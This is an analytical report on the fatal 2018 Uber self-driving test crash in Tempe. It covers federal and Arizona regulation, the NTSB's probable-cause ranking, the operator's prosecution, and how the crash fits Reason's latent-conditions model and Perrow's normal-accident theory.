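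NHTSA declined both of the NTSB's recommendations on 6 March 2020. In a letter signed by its acting administrator, James Owens, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that until they did, voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. The agency promised to reconsider once there was more consensus. It asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but the NTSB refused.

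NHTSA had a point about measurement, since the NTSB itself accepted that a standard test of how well an ADS perceives its surroundings would be difficult to develop. But an official can ask how many operators are in the car, how often someone reviews their videos, or whether the factory AEB is on without such a test. The argument is even weaker against the first recommendation, which asked NHTSA only to require developers to submit the reports.

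However, reports would achieve little if nobody checked them. A company running an automated shuttle in Las Vegas had told NHTSA that its attendants would be able to take control. When the shuttle had a minor crash in 2017, the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. The NTSB (2021) cited this case when it called NHTSA's picture of careful safety analysis before road tests "probably unrealistic". It similarly criticized AV TEST, a program for developers to volunteer information about their testing. Because NHTSA did not evaluate the submissions, developers largely ignored its guidelines, and their reports contained little technical or safety information.

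In 2021, Arizona's legislature passed a law on automated vehicles that put much of the March 2018 order into statute, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

### The case for light regulation

Supporters of Arizona's approach argue mainly that it encourages innovation and keeps the state competitive. When Governor Ducey signed the 2018 order, Smart Cities Dive quoted him as saying that "our policies and priorities must adapt to remain competitive". The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, praises the state for keeping reporting requirements minimal and limiting ADOT to powers that the statute explicitly grants. Companies then know that an official cannot suddenly impose new conditions on a project they have already paid for.

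The Heritage Foundation's *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* warns that China is moving faster toward a favorable legal framework. Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls for modernized national rules to advance safety and preserve American leadership. Owens signed NHTSA's 2020 reply and is now chief legal and policy officer at the self-driving company Nuro, but the essay gives only his personal views.

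Rules that delay automated cars will lead to more deaths if those cars eventually drive much better than people. Crashes killed 36,560 people on US roads in 2018, and Sumwalt told the Senate that most such crashes can be directly linked to human error. Safety groups also see the potential to save lives but generally want more testing and stricter evaluation first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

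Delay is a serious objection to rules that would keep a finished product off the road for years, but a less convincing one to requiring a safety plan for tests. Pennsylvania's process did not stop any of its six applicants from testing, whereas the Tempe crash kept Uber ATG off public roads for nine months. Companies reasonably complain that laws differ from state to state, but a federal review of testing plans, as the NTSB recommended, could help by giving every state the same assessment to use.

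### The rules in late 2026

There is still no federal requirement to submit a safety plan before testing an automated car with an operator on public roads. According to a regulatory agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget, there is "no uniform approach" to assessing the safety of automated vehicles. NHTSA plans a rule on this, but the entry lists it at the "prerule stage", with an advance notice to gather comments scheduled for October 2026.

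The federal government has become more interested in setting standards. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. On 3 September, the US Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, announced a national strategy, promising the first safety standards for automated vehicles' "competency" and fewer regulatory barriers (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

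The Arizona Legislature's statute, *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, allows a company to run an automated car on public roads with a licensed driver who can take over. It requires a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police only for driverless cars. ADOT now has an online form, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, for companies to complete before they test with an operator. By submitting it, a company affirms that its cars comply with the law and that only trained people it has authorized will operate or monitor them. The affirmations do not include a plan for managing crash risk or operator inattention, which the NTSB had asked Arizona to require.

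A company could therefore still test in Arizona much as Uber ATG did in March 2018. It would have to fill in the form, but Uber ATG could have truthfully affirmed that its operators were trained employees. Neither the statute nor the affirmations require a second operator, a camera that detects distraction, or working automatic emergency braking (AEB). A rule NHTSA adopted in 2024 requires AEB on new cars, but not until September 2029.

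NHTSA's planned assessment rule might not close this gap. The agenda entry describes tests of what an ADS can do and where it would be the car's sole driver, but it does not mention how companies should supervise the people who monitor unfinished systems.

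## Was it right to name the operator as the probable cause?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber ATG's failings as contributing factors. People who argue about this ranking often mix up three questions that can have different answers: what caused the crash, who was culpable, and what change would best prevent another. For example, when a four-year-old runs into the road and a car hits her, her running is a cause of the crash, but she is not culpable, and a fence may be the best way to prevent another crash.

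### What "probable cause" means

The Tempe report does not define "probable cause". Green thinks the NTSB follows an old convention in transport safety, in which the probable cause is the event closest to the accident and earlier events are contributing factors. If so, the label describes an event's place in the sequence, and a contributing factor may matter just as much as the probable cause.

Green traces the convention to Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in American air safety. But Lederer argued in a 1974 article, cited in Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), that the label "pilot error" does not tell investigators why an accident occurred. He wanted them to distinguish, for instance, errors induced by an aircraft's design from deliberate bad practice.

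In practice, the convention usually leads the NTSB to name a human cause. Green cites a 2009 review by Holden, which found that the NTSB had done so in 26 of 27 accidents. The choice is also a matter of judgment. After two planes collided over San Diego in 1978, the NTSB first named the pilots' behavior as the probable cause. It later issued a new report that agreed with a dissenting member, who had faulted the air traffic control system.

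Readers easily mistake a finding of "probable cause" for a verdict. For example, a July 2023 Associated Press story in Transport Topics, *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, reported that the NTSB had found Vasquez's inattention to be the "main cause" of the crash.

### Why critics object

The NTSB's own evidence seems to weigh against naming the operator as the probable cause. The agency writes that research on monitoring automation for failures consistently finds that "humans are very poor at this task". It calls Vasquez's distraction typical and faults Uber ATG for not anticipating it. Green finds it astonishing that the agency then named the person whom the company had put in this position.

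Closeness in time does not fully explain the ranking either. As Green points out, Herzberg was walking into the car's path in the same few seconds, but the NTSB listed her crossing only as a further factor. The software was also failing to predict her path, and the probable cause statement does not mention that failure.

The NTSB's findings suggest that Uber ATG's failure to manage predictable mistakes explains the crash better than the operator's inattention does. The Board expected the automated driving system to make mistakes because it was unfinished, and held that the danger depended on the safeguards around it. The operator was the main safeguard left, and she was not watching, but the Board considered inattention predictable too. If Uber ATG should have anticipated and managed its software's mistakes, it should have done the same for its operators' lapses. It is hard to see why the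 Board treated one predictable failure as a risk to manage and the other as the cause of the crash.

Unlike the software, Vasquez had a choice. That is a good reason to hold her culpable, but it does not make her inattention a bigger cause of the crash.

In a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed Vasquez's glances at her phone to automation complacency. He thought Uber ATG had become complacent too, and had removed the second operator partly because "everything was going so well". If Robbie Miller's email about damaged cars and unreviewed incidents was accurate, managers had less excuse for complacency than Vasquez did.

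Green would rank the causes by who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. By that measure, he ranks Uber ATG and Herzberg well above Vasquez. The company had months to design a safer test, and Herzberg could have waited for a gap in the traffic, while Vasquez had a few seconds. But Green counts Vasquez's time only from when Herzberg came into view. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes by then, and Vasquez could have stopped looking down at any point.

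### The case for the ranking

Uber ATG relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have caught this one. Green disagrees, arguing that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg and that Vasquez's looking away did not affect the outcome.

He could be right if a driver would have noticed Herzberg only at 143 feet, the distance the Tempe detective used. The car covered that distance in about 2.2 seconds, so a driver who took longer than that to react would not have braked at all. But even with the slower of the detective's two reaction times, braking would have cut the impact speed to about 12 mph.

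Green's claim also undermines his own ranking. If most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, neither automation complacency nor Uber ATG's failure to counter it made much difference, yet he lists that failure among the major causes.

Vasquez also broke a rule, unless her lawyers are right that she was reading work messages. Uber ATG prohibited phone use in the driver's seat, and leaving her personal phone alone did not require unusual concentration.

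The rest of the report contains little evidence that the NTSB considered the operator the main problem. Of its 19 findings, two concern her inattention, eleven concern Uber ATG's technology and management, and three concern regulators. The Board addressed all six of its recommendations to companies, public bodies and an association of officials.

The operator's inattention was a cause in the sense that the crash would probably not have happened without it. The same may well be true of the decision to leave her alone in the car, and this test does not show which cause mattered more. Ranking her inattention first is defensible if it means only that Vasquez missed the last good chance to prevent the crash. A clearer statement of probable cause would have included Uber ATG's reliance on a single, poorly supervised operator. The NTSB had included overreliance on automation in the probable cause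 of the Williston and Culver City crashes, but its probable cause for Tempe mentioned only the phone.

### Why Uber never faced a trial

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2018) noted that the settlement avoided a lawsuit that might have set a precedent on liability for self-driving cars. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, believe that Uber settled quickly to keep damaging evidence from coming out. That is possible, but companies also settle to limit costs and bad publicity.

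The criminal case went first to Yavapai County because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest from working with Uber on a public safety campaign. On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), Polk gave no reasons in the letter (Polk, 2019), and her office gave none either, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that a prosecution would fail. She made her decision more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber ATG's safety culture.

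Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County. This left Vasquez as the only likely defendant. Polk also recommended that an expert analyze the crash video, because she thought it probably did not accurately show what someone in the driver's seat could have seen.

### The prosecution of Vasquez

In August 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates objected that prosecutors were holding her accountable but not her employer or the carmaker.

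The charge required a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with someone driving an ordinary car, when the right comparison was with someone monitoring an automated one. The distinction is fair, but it does not clearly favor her, because watching the road is most of a monitor's job, even if a monitor may react more slowly than a driver.

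Much of the defense lawyers' motion is about Uber. It quotes an email that the lawyers say Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, sent to senior colleagues the day after the crash: "We can afford to make mistakes. We can't afford to slow down." The lawyers also say that police delegated much of their investigation to Uber, even though an Uber employee had warned a detective that the company would not be forthcoming. No trial tested these claims, and an email sent after the crash is weak evidence about the decisions that led to it.

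Kratter and Morrison are right that the NTSB's "probable cause" is not a legal conclusion, but they overstate how much its findings favor their client. They write that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns" because it first appears in the ninth finding. But the NTSB did not list its findings in order of importance. The first lists things that played no part in the crash, and the second is that the emergency services responded well.

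On 28 July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. According to Transport Topics, Morrison told the judge that with only one employee in the car, it was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. That description fits the earlier two-person arrangement better, because by the time of the crash Uber ATG had added the second person's tasks to the operator's.

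Vasquez's offense was an undesignated felony, which can become a misdemeanor if she completes her probation, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains. Unless the court changed its length, her probation ended in July 2026, so the offense may now be a misdemeanor.

Vasquez's plea established that she was guilty of endangerment, but not how much of the blame she deserved. No trial weighed her conduct against Uber's, because Uber settled with the family, Polk declined to charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty.

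### Was Vasquez a "moral crumple zone"?

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the blame protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Elish applied the idea to Tempe before the NTSB's final report and before prosecutors had charged anyone.

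One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall amid a confusing series of alarms. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a handover went wrong, only the pilot could officially have failed.

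Uber ATG's system fits this pattern closely. It logged no failure, and its design relied on the operator to step in. The early reaction also fits the pattern. Tempe's police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator. Websites and television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down.

The concept fits Vasquez's control over the car less well. She could not change how the software labeled Herzberg, but she could brake or steer at any moment, and nothing blocked her view. The pilots of Flight 447, by contrast, were trying to understand what was happening and could not. The Arizona State Law Journal article asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but an attentive operator would probably have had a few seconds.

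Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In the 1980s, a software error made it give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Unlike Vasquez, who could have seen the danger by looking up, the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the blame went to the manufacturer.

Blaming Vasquez also did not protect the technology very well. Uber stopped its tests for nine months, the NTSB criticized the company's software and management at length, and Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division in 2020. The company did avoid a criminal charge and a civil trial.

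How well the concept fits depends largely on what Vasquez was looking at. If she was watching a show, she deserved a substantial share of the blame, but it was unfair that nobody else faced a criminal penalty. If she was reading messages that Uber required her to monitor, the court punished her for following her employer's instructions, and the concept fits almost perfectly.

### What would prevent another crash?

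Deciding who was culpable does little to answer whether the operator should have been named as the probable cause. Uber ATG had 254 operators in Tempe, and prosecuting one would have left the other 253 with the same monotonous task and lack of supervision. A second person in the car or a camera that detects distraction affects every operator, including those who would never watch a show but whose attention wanders.

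Prosecution might deter some operators from using their phones, because phone use is a choice. It is much less likely to reduce complacency, which Green considers a natural response to the task. He argues that treating foreseeable errors as crimes does not make the public safer.

Some useful safety measures do not involve the operator. Green points out that Uber ATG tested its software in an SUV. Studies he cites estimate that SUVs and similar vehicles are 50 to 340 percent more likely than passenger cars to kill a pedestrian at the same impact speed. A lower car might have saved Herzberg's life, though it would not have prevented the crash.

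The main organizational remedies also did not depend on the criminal case. Uber ATG had put a second person back in its test cars 20 months before the grand jury indicted Vasquez.

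## Does the crash fit Reason's account of latent conditions?

The NTSB's statement of probable cause starts with the car's operator. The psychologist James Reason, by contrast, argued that people in the operator's position mostly inherit weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators have already built into the system.

### Active failures and latent conditions

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) draws on disasters such as the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident and the 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge to distinguish two ways people contribute to them. An active failure is an error or rule violation, usually by a front-line worker such as a pilot or train driver, that has an immediate harmful effect. A latent failure is a decision or action whose harmful effects may lie dormant for a long time. It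 does damage only when it combines with a local trigger, such as an active failure, a technical fault or unusual conditions.

Reason compared latent failures to pathogens in the body that cause disease only in combination with other factors, such as stress. An accident of this kind likewise has several causes, each necessary but none sufficient. He thought it virtually impossible to foresee every trigger, but believed that someone with enough access and knowledge could find the latent failures in advance. He therefore wanted safety specialists to concentrate on latent failures.

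Reason's main numerical evidence was an industry analysis of 180 incident reports from nuclear power plants, which identified 387 root causes. Reason estimated that operators had initiated about 8 percent of these. That figure seems to count only failures to follow procedures and omit categories such as miscommunication, so the true share may have been higher.

Reason pictured an organization as a series of planes, one behind the other. They run from senior decision makers through line management and working conditions to the work itself, and then to the defenses that protect people when something goes wrong. For an accident to happen, the gaps in these planes must line up. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched the first version of this picture on a napkin in a pub in 1987.

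An accident is organizational, in Reason's sense, when decisions made elsewhere in the organization created most of the conditions for it and the people at the scene mainly triggered it.

Reason revised the model several times. In 1993 he added a direct path from management decisions to the defenses, because accident reports had shown him that a disaster could happen without any active failure. In his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organisational Accidents*, he replaced "latent failures" with "latent conditions" on Wreathall's advice, since a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. He also noted there that the productive and protective parts of a system are often hard to separate, because a pilot, for example, is both. The best-known and simplest version, with slices of Swiss cheese, comes from an article he wrote for doctors in 2000.

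Reason's 1997 changes to his account fit the Tempe crash well. Uber ATG had a plausible reason for most of its decisions, and its software and operator each had to do the work and also guard against the dangers of that work.

### The defenses in Tempe

The table applies Reason's terms to the crash, using the NTSB's record and the press reports on Uber ATG. People can know about a decision without recognizing the danger it creates, so the last column separates the two where the evidence allows.

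| Defense | Condition that weakened it | Who created it | When | Known before the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path prediction | Loss of tracking history with each new label; no crossing goal away from crosswalks | Uber ATG's engineers | Not given | Operators often met people crossing midblock, but there is no record of a warning about these rules |
| The ADS's emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | Uber ATG | November 2017 (reported) | Yes, a deliberate choice that relied on the operator |
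| Volvo's AEB | Off while the ADS was driving | Uber ATG, with access from Volvo | Not given | Decision yes; danger unclear |
| Second operator | One person per car | Uber ATG | September–October 2017 | Yes, Robbie Miller proposed reversing it on 13 March |
| The remaining operator's attention | Long, monotonous shifts alone | Uber ATG | From autumn 2017 | Partly, from 18 phone violations and earlier research on complacency |
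| Video checks | Rare, and usually only after a report | Uber ATG's managers | Until the crash | Supervisors knew that they rarely checked |
| Official review | No safety plan required for tests with an operator | Arizona and NHTSA | 2015–2018 | Decision yes; Arizona advertised it |
| Signs against crossing | Brick paving that looked like a footpath | Not given | Not given | No recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years |

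Most of these conditions existed months before the crash, and none of them alone was enough to kill anyone. The active failure was the final look down by the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. If she was watching a show and not reading work messages, that look was what Reason called a violation, a deliberate breach of a rule.

Elaine Herzberg had no role in Uber's organization, so her crossing is best treated as a local trigger. According to Macrae, police calculated that she needed to walk only 2.1 feet farther to pass safely in front of the car. At her estimated speed, that would have taken less than half a second. With slightly different timing, the same latent conditions would have produced a near miss, and the NTSB would probably never have investigated them. This supports Reason's advice to look for latent conditions without waiting for a trigger.

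The software's behavior in the last seconds before the crash is harder to classify. Reason's active failures are human acts, and his triggers include technical faults, but Uber ATG's software was working as its engineers had designed it. It seems best to treat the design as the latent condition and an unusual-looking pedestrian at night as the circumstance that exposed it.

Reason also explained why managers tend to favor production over safety. Money spent on production brings quick and fairly certain results, while the benefit of a safety measure is mostly that accidents don't happen. Uber ATG's move to one operator fits this explanation. The company could run more cars immediately, and losing the second operator did no visible harm for about five months. The public record does not establish that managers reasoned this way.

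Reason borrowed a classification in which organizations respond to warnings by denying the problem, repairing it locally or reforming the whole system. When Uber ATG caught 18 operators using phones, it fired or retrained them but left the system they worked in unchanged, which is a typical local repair. After the crash, it created a safety department and reorganized, which was closer to reform.

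### How closely the NTSB follows the model

Four of the NTSB's 19 findings concern "safety redundancy" or "redundancies". The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's AEB without fully replacing it "removed a layer of safety redundancy", and that turning it back on added one. It also found that the effect of removing a layer depends on which other layers exist and how capable they are. These findings are very close to Reason's picture of successive defenses.

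Larouzee and Le Coze trace Reason's layers to "defense in depth", a principle that Wreathall brought from nuclear engineering. NTSB investigators could have learned it from nuclear engineering or from aviation, so the resemblance does not prove that they took the idea from Reason.

Chairman Sumwalt's remark about the "last link of a long chain" came even closer to Reason's account. He introduced it by saying "Safety starts at the top", according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019). Reason likewise thought that people higher in an organization have more opportunity to create latent failures. Sumwalt also called the failings of the system and the operator "symptoms", which matches Reason's medical comparison.

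"Layers" describes these decisions better than "links in a chain", because each event in a chain leads to the next. Switching off Volvo's AEB did not lead Uber ATG to remove the second operator. The decisions were separate, but they were much more dangerous in combination.

Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote in his concurring statement that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". This is nearly the same as Reason's distinction between latent failures, which people can find in advance, and triggers, which they mostly cannot.

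The Board's probable cause differs more from Reason's approach, because it puts the active failure first.

### How much a second layer helps

An illustrative calculation shows why losing a layer matters. Suppose someone walks into the car's path and Uber ATG's software does not respond. In Volvo's simulation, its AEB failed to avoid Herzberg in 3 of 20 variations, or 15 percent. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both happening together is:

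0.15 × 0.34 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent

Without automatic emergency braking (AEB), only the operator is left to prevent a failure, and the chance of one is 34 percent, nearly seven times the chance with AEB.

Neither 5 nor 34 percent is a true probability of failure. The 34 percent measures where one person was looking on one trip, not whether she could have reacted in time. A driver would often still have time to brake after a one-second glance down, and can miss a pedestrian in dark clothes even while watching the road.

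The AEB figure comes from Volvo's 20 variations of the same crossing, which are not a random sample of the pedestrians a test car meets, and it assumes ideal sensors. Counting the three low-speed impacts as complete failures also understates the AEB's value.

The calculation also assumes the operator is no more likely to look away when the AEB fails than at other times. If that is wrong, we have to multiply 15 percent by the chance that the operator is looking away when the AEB fails, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The table shows the effect of people becoming less attentive because they trust the backup.

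| Backup | Backup fails | Operator looks away | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34% | 34% |
| AEB, with attention unchanged | 15% | 34% | 5% |
| AEB, with a less attentive operator | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| AEB, with an operator who never watches | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| A weaker backup, with a very inattentive operator | 40% | 85% | 34% |

With Volvo's figure, the backup more than halves the risk even if the operator never watches the road. But a backup that fails in 40 percent of cases would not reduce the risk if it led the operator to look away 85 percent of the time.

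### Why the defenses were not independent

Most of the protections in the car relied on the operator, Vasquez. The braking delay, the rule against hard braking and the late alarm all depended on her to step in, and Arizona required very little of companies that kept a person in the car. When she looked down, all these safeguards became weaker at once, so they did not work as separate layers.

Uber ATG's emergency braking also depended on its prediction software, because the car could not brake for a danger the software had not yet recognized. Volvo's AEB relied on neither that software nor the operator, so it was the car's most independent protection. Still, it was not completely independent, because darkness can make a pedestrian harder for both a camera and a person to see.

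The layers also affected one another over time. Reliable software can make its operator complacent, so improving one layer can weaken another.

Removing the second operator weakened three of Uber ATG's defenses: the extra observer, the remaining operator's attention, and the video checks, which usually followed a colleague's report. Uber ATG's managers may have thought the change affected only one of them.

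### Did the defenses have holes, or were they missing?

Uber ATG switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking entirely and removed the second operator from the car. Reason's Swiss cheese picture doesn't show the removal of whole defenses like these, because it represents weaknesses as holes in defenses that are still in place.

Reason answered this in 1990, ten years before his paper on the Swiss cheese model. He wrote that a significant number of accidents come from the "deliberate or unwitting disabling of defences", for reasons that seem sensible at the time. At Chernobyl, the test plan required the emergency cooling system to be off, and the operators later disabled the reactor's remaining protections.

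In that example, operators disabled the defenses for a single test. At Uber ATG, managers and engineers disabled them months in advance, and their decisions applied to every trip. The 1993 version of the model fits this case better because it includes a direct path from management decisions to the defenses.

A more serious difficulty is that the car had few defenses left. Reason was writing about well-defended systems such as nuclear plants, in which he thought the chance of one unsafe act getting through every layer was "vanishingly small". In Tempe, once the software had failed to predict a pedestrian's path, her safety depended largely on whether one person was watching. Reason expected simpler systems with fewer defenses to need fewer latent failures for an accident, so the crash still fits his theory. But the popular image of many holes lining up by rare coincidence makes the crash look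 more a matter of bad luck than it was.

The Swiss cheese diagram may also draw attention away from the best remedy. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey in which most health professionals took the diagram to mean that fixing a hole would improve safety, but few chose adding a barrier. After the Tempe crash, Uber ATG restored two barriers, the second operator and Volvo's AEB, and these were among its most useful changes.

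### Is this only hindsight?

After a crash, almost any earlier decision can look like a latent condition. Larouzee and Le Coze accept that deeper investigations will find more of them. They quote a 2004 paper by Young and colleagues, who warned that investigations based on Reason's model can become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders". In his 1997 book, Reason himself worried that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward causes distant from the accident.

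In his 1990 article, Reason set a stricter test. He wrote that the comparison of latent failures with pathogens would fail if people could identify those failures only after an accident.

Some of the conditions in Tempe pass this test easily. Five days before the crash, Miller proposed restoring the second operator, so hindsight cannot explain that concern. Uber ATG also knew that some operators used their phones, because it had caught them. Volvo's AEB is a less clear case. Uber ATG knew that its cars were running without it, but there is no public evidence that anyone warned how dangerous this would be with only one operator on board.

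The way the software discarded tracking histories fits Reason's account least well. A closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle might well have revealed the problem, but that particular test is much easier to think of after the crash.

Uber ATG's missing drug tests were not a latent condition of the crash because they played no part in it. They looked ominous after someone had died, which shows how an investigation can include too much.

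Even if people could have identified a condition before the crash, we would still not know how much it increased the risk. Reason accepted that every system contains some latent failures. A proper test would compare many developers, for instance by checking whether those with two operators per car had fewer dangerous incidents per mile. Reason called for this kind of evidence in 1990, and a single crash cannot provide it.

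Reason later conceded that no decisive experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and said he had never intended it as a scientific model in that sense. This is a reasonable defense of a practical tool. But an investigator could probably make the model fit most serious accidents, so its good fit with Tempe is only weak evidence for the theory.

### Does the picture leave out how the gaps interact?

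Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes barriers are independent and leaves it partly to chance whether the holes line up. Other critics say the model does not explain how organizational, local and individual causes are connected. Tempe seems to illustrate both objections, since the defenses there depended so heavily on one another.

Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics have considered only the simplified version from 2000. In the 1990 article, one management failure, such as poor training, can cause several workplace problems, and one workplace problem, such as time pressure, can have several causes in management. Gaps in different layers can therefore have a common origin. A 1995 version also included feedback between the levels of an organization, although Reason soon abandoned it. In 2008 he insisted that the model was still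 "systemic", and argued that no single view of accidents was right and that practical usefulness mattered more.

The reply works well for influences that run from management down to the workplace. Uber ATG's wish to run more cars, for example, affected staffing, the operator's workload and the chance that a colleague would report a violation. The reply works less well for the influence of one defense on another. Reason came close to describing this when he wrote that elaborate defenses make a system opaque to the people who control it and leave them with little to do except monitor. But neither his planes nor his slices of cheese show that a smoothly running system can make its monitor less attentive.

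This omission could have misled someone who used the picture to judge how safe the tests were. In February 2018, a manager at Uber ATG could have counted the prediction software, the emergency braking, the alarm and the operator as four layers of protection. But if the software recognized a pedestrian too late, the other three all depended on the operator watching the road.

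## Does the crash fit Perrow's account of a system accident?

Reason's diagrams do not show how one safeguard can weaken another. Such interactions are central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

### Two kinds of accident

In *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow traced the accident at Three Mile Island to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor's core melted.

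Perrow thought that two properties make a system prone to system accidents. One is interactive complexity: the parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. The revised edition of *Normal Accidents* (1999) gives the example of a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The wreck tore a hole where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. The cargo could affect the engine because they were close together, though nobody had designed a connection between them.

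Most interactions are simpler, and Perrow calls these linear. They either follow the sequence that the designers expected or are unplanned but visible. For example, if a crane's cable fails while its load hangs over a boiler, the crane operator knows what will happen next.

The other property is tight coupling, in which one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that people can do little to intervene. They have no time to improvise, so they depend on backups that the designers built in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher.

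A system accident occurs when several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. Component failure accidents are much more common. In these, something fails and the harm follows in an expected sequence. When a dam breaks, for example, people may be unable to stop the flood, but they can understand it. Perrow's components include the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.

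Perrow called system accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, even if rare.

Better management can prevent component failure accidents, but Perrow thought it could not eliminate system accidents. He believed that the company running Three Mile Island had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but that one would eventually have happened even if it had tried harder. So Uber ATG's poor safety management does not by itself rule out that the Tempe crash was a system accident.

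### How a safeguard can add risk

Perrow also doubted that more safeguards always make a system safer. He cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who studied common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several components. Engineers' main defense against these failures was to add backup components, but Hagen concluded that the added complexity was the main source of such failures.

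Uber ATG faced a version of this problem with two automatic braking systems in one car. The two could interfere with each other, so running both could have caused a crash as well as prevented one. Switching off Volvo's system removed this interference but also the backup. After the crash, the companies restored the backup by adding a rule for conflicting brake commands, another part that could fail.

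Action suppression is a clearer example of a safeguard that added risk. Uber ATG introduced the one-second delay to protect against false alarms, but in Tempe it withheld braking when the hazard was real.

### The case for a system accident

Nothing in the car broke, the ADS logged no fault, and most of the rules that contributed to the crash had an understandable purpose. The software kept changing its label for Herzberg and discarded her tracking history whenever the label changed, so it could not predict that she would cross. Either behavior would have done much less harm without the other.

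The system's prediction came late, and its rules then withheld hard braking and left the operator to intervene. She got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. After months of mostly uneventful driving, she had probably learned that she could look away.

The car also had several of the features that Perrow associates with complex systems:

- **Common-mode connections:** an object's label determined its goal, and a change of label erased its history, so one mistake could spoil both of the software's ways of predicting a path.
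- **Proximity:** the two companies' radars could interfere because they were on the same car.
- **Indirect information:** according to the NTSB, the tablet displayed the route and the car's movement while driving. The operator had to infer from the car's behavior whether the software had understood what was ahead.
- **Feedback loops:** the better the software drove, the less reason the operator had to watch it.

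In its last moments before the crash, the system was too tightly coupled for anyone to improvise a response. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and action suppression took up one second of that.

Macrae makes a similar case, applying Perrow's two properties to the crash and identifying four "structural" patterns of risk. Small disruptions could grow, one failure could lead quickly to the next, the system depended on constant human vigilance, and new software reached public roads with few controls. He concludes that these patterns let a failure in the algorithms rapidly become a disaster on the street.

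Macrae's last pattern usefully extends Perrow's theory by applying coupling to more than the final seconds. If a company can put new software on the road without passing a fixed set of tests, a programming mistake can endanger pedestrians before anyone has much time to find it. Frequent updates also make earlier trips less informative. Uber ATG's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but not always with the software in the car that night.

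His example of a feature that lets disruptions grow is less convincing. He writes that action suppression turned a minor disruption, a pedestrian crossing the road, into a critical situation, but the suppression began only when the situation was already critical. The lost tracking history fits his description better, because it let several seconds pass in which gentle braking would have been enough.

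Macrae mainly aims to classify sources of risk and does not test whether each interaction was unexpected. That test is essential to Perrow's distinction between system accidents and component failure accidents, because failures can follow one another quickly in both.

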